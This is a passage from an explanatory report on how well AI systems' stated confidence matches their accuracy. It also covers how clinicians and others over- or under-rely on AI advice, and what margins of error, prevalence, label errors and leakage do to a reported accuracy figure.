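| Threshold | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Cases for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 179 | 17.9% | 0 |
| 60% | 900 | 129 | 14.3% | 100 |
| 85% | 700 | 49 | 7.0% | 300 |
| 99% | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 600 |

The hospital has these choices only because the model discriminates well. A model that gave 82.1% confidence to every case would be just as accurate and as well calibrated, but the hospital could only accept all of its answers or none.

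Calibration determines whether the hospital gets the error rate it expects. Another model might rank the cases in the same order, and so allow the same choices in principle, but state confidences of 99.9%, 98%, 95% and 90%. If the hospital set the threshold at 85%, expecting no more than 15% of the answers to be wrong, this model would answer every case and make 179 errors. The hospital could avoid this by choosing the threshold from error rates measured on its own labelled cases.

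Many language models give their highest confidence to so many answers that no confidence threshold filters out wrong answers well. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, asked Qwen3-8B whether its own trivia answers were correct and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence. Even the strictest threshold that accepted any answers accepted 24% of the wrong answers.

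Abstention can also stop working when the data change. Lehmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved when their networks skipped the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. The benefit shrank to zero as the images got worse, because many of the errors had high confidence. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, but confidence was high enough that the networks would still have classified almost every image. The liver-tumour networks described earlier did better, since their confidence tended to fall where their outlines were worse. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that a network's activations might be a more reliable sign of unfamiliar images than its confidence, but they leave open whether using them would improve calibration.

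### Agreement among repeated samples

Agreement among a language model's repeated samples can be used to estimate confidence without labelled cases, but it has no guarantee. It can be much better calibrated than the model's own judgement of its answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that agreement among ten samples had a calibration error of 0.220 for GPT-4.1 and 0.170 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' own judgements, measured by the probability of "yes", had errors of 0.547 and 0.409.

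Wang and Stengel-Eskin improved on this by also asking the model to rate rival answers separately. A model might give 60% each to the claims that an actor was born in 1980 and that he was born in 1990. Their method divides each rating by the 120% total to get 50%, then averages that with the agreement among samples. The calibration error fell to 0.089 for GPT-4.1 and 0.088 for Gemini. Without access to token probabilities, however, the method separated GPT-4.1's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.605, compared with 0.750 for plain agreement.

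Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how poorly agreement between samples detects errors that a model repeats. They drew 15 samples per question, separated errors that every sample repeated from errors that varied, and tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the samples differ in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for repeated errors was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

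A frontier model's samples can also agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined answers to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and found that one frontier model was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, identifies the model as GPT-4.1. The 48% is a rough figure because, as Althoubi adds, the data came from students' runs with no record of the exact model versions.

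Asking a second model may help, but the evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. However, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports an exploratory check in which confident errors often recurred across models from different companies.

Reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. He measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question would match. This probability rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the smaller model on one set of maths problems, it rose from 38% to 51%. The pattern held when he compared only problems the model often got wrong in both modes.

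Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%, so taking the most common answer remained useful overall. But the remaining errors were more likely to be the most common answer. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to samples with higher confidence. In 280 combinations of method, model and question set, this never beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin. A higher probability for the answer's tokens predicted a correct answer with reasoning off, but a wrong answer with reasoning on.

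### Training models to state their confidence

A developer can train a language model with a reward based on a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score when stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score is one example. A common reward is

reward = y − (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 95% confidence earns 0.9975. A wrong answer loses 0.9025 with 95% confidence but only 0.0025 with 5%.

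This training has an advantage over sample agreement because it requires an answer key, so it penalizes the model each time it confidently repeats an error. It helps on new questions only if what the model learns carries over to them.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and tested it on eight sets of maths questions and eight sets of other questions, including trivia and reading comprehension. They compared training with the Brier reward alone to a version that first trained the model on examples spread evenly over the whole range of confidence. They added this step to correct the original model's lack of low-confidence answers.

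| Training | Maths: calibration error | Maths: AUROC | Other: calibration error | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 points | 0.72 | 46.9 points | 0.66 |
| Brier reward | 14.5 points | 0.82 | 31.2 points | 0.69 |
| Balanced examples, then Brier reward | 8.6 points | 0.86 | 18.2 points | 0.71 |

The Brier reward improved discrimination on these benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' report that it did not improve during training. Both versions also helped on questions unlike those in training, but the better one still left a gap of about 18 points between confidence and accuracy on those questions, too large for anyone to rely on its percentages as stated.

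Another method trains a model to express more confidence when its sampled answers agree, which requires no answer key. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question, added a phrase such as "it is likely" or "it is certain" according to how well the samples agreed, and trained the model on the resulting sentences. On a scale where 1 means that wording matches agreement and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated, OLMo2 13B improved from 0.52 to 0.78. The training reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The method doesn't check whether answers are correct, so if all ten samples contain the same mistake, the training sentence presents it as certain.

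In a preregistered study, Cacioli tried and failed to train Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to state its own consistency. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set a target confidence between 5% and 95%. To avoid teaching the model false answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions where its most common answer was right. After training, the AUROC of stated confidence had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the preregistered rules called for stopping.

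Cacioli traced the failure to the filter, which had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. The model could reduce its loss by stating about 95% every time. When he retrained it on all 2,000 questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model that received the same targets in random order stayed at chance, so the format of the training examples does not explain the gain.

This second result was unplanned and comes from one training run of one model. The new model gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%, so both confidence levels were off by about 17 or 18 points. They could still be useful for abstention, because accepting only the answers at 95% would cut the error rate from about 50% to 23% and leave half the questions for a person. But accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training,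 so some of the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones may come from changes in the answers themselves.

### Steering internal signals

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Miao and Ungar found separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence, and used both in a two-step correction. A probe first uses the model's activations to estimate its chance of solving a problem. A program then adds enough of the confidence direction to bring the model's stated confidence close to that estimate.

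On maths problems, the calibration error of stated confidence fell from 35.1 to 3.3 points for Mistral-7B, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. The method requires access to the model's activations and a set of questions with known answers for fitting the probe. Miao and Ungar also averaged 50 steered ratings for each question, which would take a lot of computation in ordinary use.

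The probe provides all the information about accuracy, so a developer could display its estimate and skip the steering. Miao and Ungar showed that a confidence direction taken from maths problems could raise or lower stated confidence on other kinds of question. But they reported calibration only on maths, so their results do not show whether the corrected figures would be accurate on those other questions.

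Separate tests of probes suggest that steering would work less well under distribution shift and on errors that a model repeats. Tan and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. It separated right answers from errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.92, but the AUROC was 0.79 for errors that the model repeated in every sample, and fell to 0.73 when they trained the probe on trivia instead. Steering towards such a probe's estimate would leave the model stating high confidence in some of these repeated errors. Adding a probe that read a second model's activations raised the 0.79 to 0.87, but required running both models on every answer.

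## How people respond to exact and confident answers

No method of correcting confidence removes every confident error, so people who read a system's answers have to catch the rest. They usually can't look up the truth and so must judge an answer by what they already know and by how exact and certain it sounds.

### Exact numbers as a sign of knowledge

People judge each other's knowledge partly by how exact their figures are. The psychologists Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in two experiments, published in 2014 and described in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (2013). In the first, 187 undergraduates read ten questions with other people's supposed answers and estimated how confident each person had been. They judged someone who answered "2,611 miles" to be more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles".

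In the second study, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of items after seeing suggestions from an audience, and chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who suggested more exact prices, such as $63 rather than $60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that this is a response to apparent confidence, which a charlatan can fake.

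People also prefer narrow ranges, even when they know the ranges are wrong. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked participants to rank estimates of quantities such as the number of member countries in the United Nations in 1987. One estimate was 140 to 150 and another was 50 to 300. The researchers told participants that the true number was 159, which only the wider range contains, but 90% preferred the narrower one.

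Yaniv and Foster explain this preference as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. The preference is reasonable for many purposes, since 150 is close to 159 and "50 to 300" is nearly useless. It is less reasonable for a drug dose, where a narrow miss can do harm. The preference can also make a system that gives honest, wide ranges look worse to its users than an overprecise one.

People who give estimates seem to respond to the same pressure. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, and only 43% of the ranges did. The typical person would have had to make their ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people give narrow ranges partly because listeners appreciate an informative answer at once but find out later, if ever, whether it was accurate.

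When people answer questions, exactness is a weak sign of accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, had 40 people read 40 facts and then answer questions about 20 of them from memory. More exact answers tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.22. But seven participants never rounded, and their average error was 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else. They seem to have typed meaningless final digits when they didn't know the answer.

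Seven people are too few to prove much, but a language model also gives an exact dose whether or not it learned the answer in training. Trusting exact figures slightly more than round ones helps a little with most people's answers, but may not help with a model's.

Readers might be able to unlearn their response to exact answers. According to Zhang and Schwarz (2013), exactness stops influencing listeners once they have reason to doubt a speaker's expertise or trustworthiness. That research concerned human speakers, though, and a doctor who has found a program useful for months has little reason to doubt it.

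### What users infer from a model's explanation

Chatbots usually explain their answers, so users can judge the explanation as well as the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well users can tell from an explanation whether the answer is right. In the study, 301 people in the United States each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which participants never saw.

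The first experiment, with 122 of the participants, used explanations in each model's ordinary style. This table shows how well the token probabilities and the users' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | AUROC of token probabilities | AUROC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
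| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Users did only slightly better than chance, although the models' token probabilities contained much better information. The users' estimates were also worse calibrated than the token probabilities for all three models, and were mostly too high on the multiple-choice questions.

The choice of questions probably explains part of the overestimate. The researchers wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many questions that were hard for the models, which answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high for that reason alone. This kind of overestimate doesn't affect the AUROCs.

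In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the certainty and length of the explanations for the other 179 participants. They instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words.

Participants gave clearly lower estimates when the model wrote that it was not sure, and clearly higher estimates when the explanation was longer. The extra text did not help them detect errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be chance.

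In this experiment, the researchers showed every question with every style of wording, so the wording had no connection with the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of a connection, they then analyzed only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" with a low token probability. In this subset, users' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment. This result is a simulation from existing responses, and nobody in the study used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Users of such a chatbot might do better with practice, or they might stop noticing the hedges.

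Matching the wording helped participants recognise doubtful answers but did not help them choose better ones, because they didn't know enough to correct the model. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose their own answer after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Automation bias

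The participants in that study were not experts and had nothing at stake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, also affects professionals. It causes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

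| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The study did not use a real AI product, and users might soon stop trusting one that was wrong in 30% of cases. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so the drop includes both the harm from bad advice and the loss of useful help.

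A randomized trial with a real chatbot found a smaller effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In mid-2025 they diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

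Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, it was about 28 points on each. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably larger, since only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

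This trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below its unaided level. The review also reports that correct advice multiplied the chance of a correct decision by ten. This presumably refers to the odds, because a chance above 10% can't rise tenfold.

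Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label.

### Aircraft identification

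*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied a military task with a much larger sample, about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested.

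Participants changed their answer after 23% of suggestions. With AI suggestions, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

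The rate of changed answers is a poor measure of automation bias because good advice also leads people to change wrong answers to right ones. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. It is sensible for someone who can barely do the task to accept advice from a supposedly well-tested system.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated right AI advice from wrong. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study. On the easier images, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

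Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training explain the difference. That is possible, but they had no untrained cadets for comparison, and they surveyed the cadets three years after the public. The cadets also got 77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the public. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

### Rejecting sound advice

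Algorithm aversion is the rejection of an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. It can be just as harmful as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

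In their own experiment, both cadets and the public reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make this error very common, but the figure is doubtful. They report counting only suggestions that contradicted a participant's first answer, yet their totals of 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, which should be about 1,580 and 519. If the count included suggestions that agreed with the first answer, many of the supposed rejections came from people who kept an answer that was already right.

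A randomized trial with 50 US physicians provides better evidence. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Their median scores were 76% and 74% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so the physicians who could use it gained very little of that advantage.

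Some participants in the trial may have read a good answer and dismissed it. Others may never have received one, because they wrote their own prompts, which may have been worse than the researchers'. The trial's scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. Neither trust surveys nor the share of advice people accept can measure it. Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Three doctors use it in different ways, and overriding an answer means giving the opposite one.

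| Doctor's approach | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only the errors | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |

The first two doctors accept the same share of the advice and might report the same level of trust, but one makes no errors and the other makes 32. The second doctor's acceptance rate exactly matches the program's accuracy, but this doctor makes more errors than one who accepts all the advice.

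To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know what each person would have answered alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) recorded this for 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and judged whether each citation supported it. They could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with help.

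Chanda and colleagues then looked at the decisions in which relying on CORA could change the result. Physicians should switch to CORA's answer when it is right and theirs is wrong, and keep their own when the reverse is true.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
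| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The paper emphasises the 15 cases in which physicians gave up a right answer, apparently because a citation supported CORA's wrong one. This is a serious risk, but the numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have been more likely to judge that the citation supported it.

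The same table shows that rejecting good advice caused more errors than accepting bad advice. Physicians abandoned a right answer in 17 cases where CORA was wrong, but failed to adopt CORA's right answer in 61. CORA was right on about 88% of the questions that three physicians rated, so the group would probably have scored higher by accepting all of its answers. This doesn't justify blind acceptance, because the count treats every error as equally harmful and CORA may do worse on real patients than on exam questions. But a hospital that tried only to reduce automation bias among these physicians could easily have made their decisions worse.

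### Displayed confidence and hedged wording

A displayed confidence score can help users decide which answers to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green warning light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

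Each case's rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. These models had no particular reason to share the errors that the researchers had planted, so they probably detected those errors better than they would detect ChatGPT's natural mistakes, which other models sometimes repeat. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which one helped. A score that is high for wrong answers, as many models' stated confidence is, could make physicians less careful.

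Participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues responded strongly to hedged wording, but they did so whether or not the answer was right. Hedging every answer would therefore reduce trust in good advice along with bad. Hedges improve reliance only if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong and users have some way to find a better answer. Hedging is also a problem for developers who want popular products, because Yaniv and Foster found that people like informative answers.

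Explaining AI advice has had mixed results. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its misleading answers, although the estimate of that influence was extremely imprecise.

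Spitzer and colleagues had better results with radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Some of these differences may come from how easy the answers were to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

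### Training and deciding first

The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. The cadets' results are encouraging, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they receive AI training. But the physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of AI training, and planted errors still lowered their scores substantially. Training may have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

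A physician also can't use general lessons about AI errors to identify which of today's six recommendations is wrong. Practicing with a particular system and getting feedback on its errors might be more useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies.

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. Answering first gives people a chance to notice evidence that the AI's answer might have led them to overlook, and it makes disagreements visible. But it takes time, and people who have committed to a wrong answer may be reluctant to abandon it.

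In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered before seeing CORA's answer. They still gave up more than a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong, and failed to correct more than a third of their wrong answers when it was right. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Physicians made better diagnoses with AI in either role than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

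### When human review adds little protection

Organisations often respond to the risk of AI errors by requiring a person to approve each output. To catch an error, the reviewer must notice something the system missed or misjudged, which takes time and usually information from outside the system. A doctor can get that information by examining the patient, but not by reading only the program's summary and its 94% score. An officer who has seconds to approve a target from the same image the software classified has little time and no outside information.

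In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants often had no way to check the AI's suggestion. They changed their answers after AI advice more often than in the easier rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that automation bias increases as answers become harder to verify independently. Organisations are most likely to want a second opinion when answers are hard to verify.

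Checking a system's outputs also becomes harder as the system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 200 correct outputs in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

Even an attentive reviewer can do as much harm as good. Suppose a program chooses between two diagnoses and is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches half of its 50 errors corrects 25 cases. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 right answers, that adds about 28 errors, and accuracy is slightly lower than with no reviewer. The review may still be worthwhile if the 25 corrected errors were the dangerous ones, but the hospital would have to measure both the corrected and the added errors to find out.

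Errors of omission can escape review. If a program screens 10,000 scans and sends the 300 most suspicious to a radiologist, the radiologist can dismiss false alarms among the 300 but will never see a cancer in the other 9,700. A radiologist who reads every scan has a chance to find it, but may still miss it because the program did not flag it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites a study in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers that they had identified correctly without it.

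## What a reported accuracy figure leaves out

A hospital deciding how closely its doctors should check a diagnostic program will usually start from the program's reported accuracy. Suppose a company claims that its program is 94.0% accurate. That figure comes from a test, so it's better evidence than the program's own confidence. But it can also be falsely precise, and the hospital can't tell from it alone how often the program will be right about the hospital's patients.

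### The margin of error

Suppose the program was right in 188 of 200 test cases. Each case is worth half a percentage point, so the nearest possible scores were 93.5% and 94.5%, and the ".0" adds nothing. Another 200 patients would probably have given a different score anyway. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express that uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

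If a program gets 188 of 200 test cases right, its measured accuracy is 94%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 97%. The result is consistent with a program that errs once in ten cases or once in nearly thirty. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. With 752 right out of 800, accuracy is still 94%, and the interval runs from about 92% to 95%.

A simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails for very high scores. If the program had been right in all 200 cases, that formula would give a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval would run from 98.1% to 100%.

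A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty about an AI agent's accuracy. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks that require an agent to rerun the code behind a scientific paper. Several agents completed 37 of the 39 tasks, a score of 94.9% with a confidence interval of 83% to 99%. Even for the agent that completed all 39, the interval starts at 91%.

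### Related cases

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 200 cases are four images from each of 50 patients. If the program misreads one image of a patient, it will probably misread the others, so four images of one patient provide less information than images of four different patients would. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 200 images provide only as much information as 80 independent cases, and the interval widens to about 87% to 97%.

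Repeated questions have the same effect in tests of language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 easy questions, grouped into 136 families of four similar versions, to each model six times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly. Treating its 3,264 answers as independent would give a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The paper resampled whole families instead, which gave a margin of 1.5 points.

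The right margin of error also depends on what the accuracy figure is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because the test contains only a sample of those questions. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A hospital cares about generalized accuracy because it will use the model on patients other than the 200 in the test.

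### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

Accuracy combines sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the program flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the program clears. Suppose both are 95%, and the program screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the condition. It flags 95 of the 100 people who have it. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. Only 95 of the 590 people flagged have the condition, so the positive predictive value is about 16%.

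The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. This table applies it to the same program in four populations of 10,000.

| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
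| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

The program's accuracy is 95% in every row. In the last row, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate, although it would miss everyone who was ill.

Developers have a good reason to test on populations like the one in the first row. A random sample of 200 people at 1% prevalence would contain about two with the condition, far too few to measure sensitivity. But a company that tested on a sample in which half the people had the condition could truthfully advertise that 95% of its alarms were right. In a screening clinic with 1% prevalence, only about 16% would be. Even that may be optimistic, because screening tends to find earlier and milder disease, which is harder to detect.

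The program could still be useful at the clinic. Of the 9,410 people it clears, only five have the condition, and a second test could identify which of the 590 people it flags actually have the condition. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost and risk of the second test.

### Errors in the reference standard

An accuracy figure measures agreement with a reference standard, which can itself be wrong. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect program scores 97%. Such errors can also raise a score. If the same doctors labelled the training and test images, a program can learn their habitual mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them.

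An earlier audit of τ-bench, the source of the simulated customer service tasks in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. They found that the agents were clearly more accurate on these 26 tasks than on the full set, and that calibration improved even more noticeably.

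Errors in the answer key lower an agent's measured calibration, because a confident, correct answer looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the same research, warns that test errors can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. Some published findings of overconfidence are probably exaggerated for this reason.

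Even simple questions can be faulty. Kelly and colleagues wrote their own in families, each with an original question and its variants. They had four people try each original and kept the 251 families where at least three people solved it. An audit then removed 115 of those families for ambiguous wording or images, wrong answers, unfaithful variants or grading problems.

Grading adds its own errors. In the final test, one AI model graded the answers. A second model, from another company, reviewed only the answers graded wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly right. This review could not find wrong answers that the first model had accepted.

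### Leaked test items

Leakage means that test items, or close copies of them, were available to a system during training. A language model may have been trained on a test published on the web. A medical program may have been trained on one scan of a patient and tested on another scan of the same patient. Suppose a program scored 94% on 200 test cases, but 100 of those cases had leaked and it got all of them right. It then got 88 of the 100 new cases right, so its accuracy on new patients would be nearer 88% than 94%.

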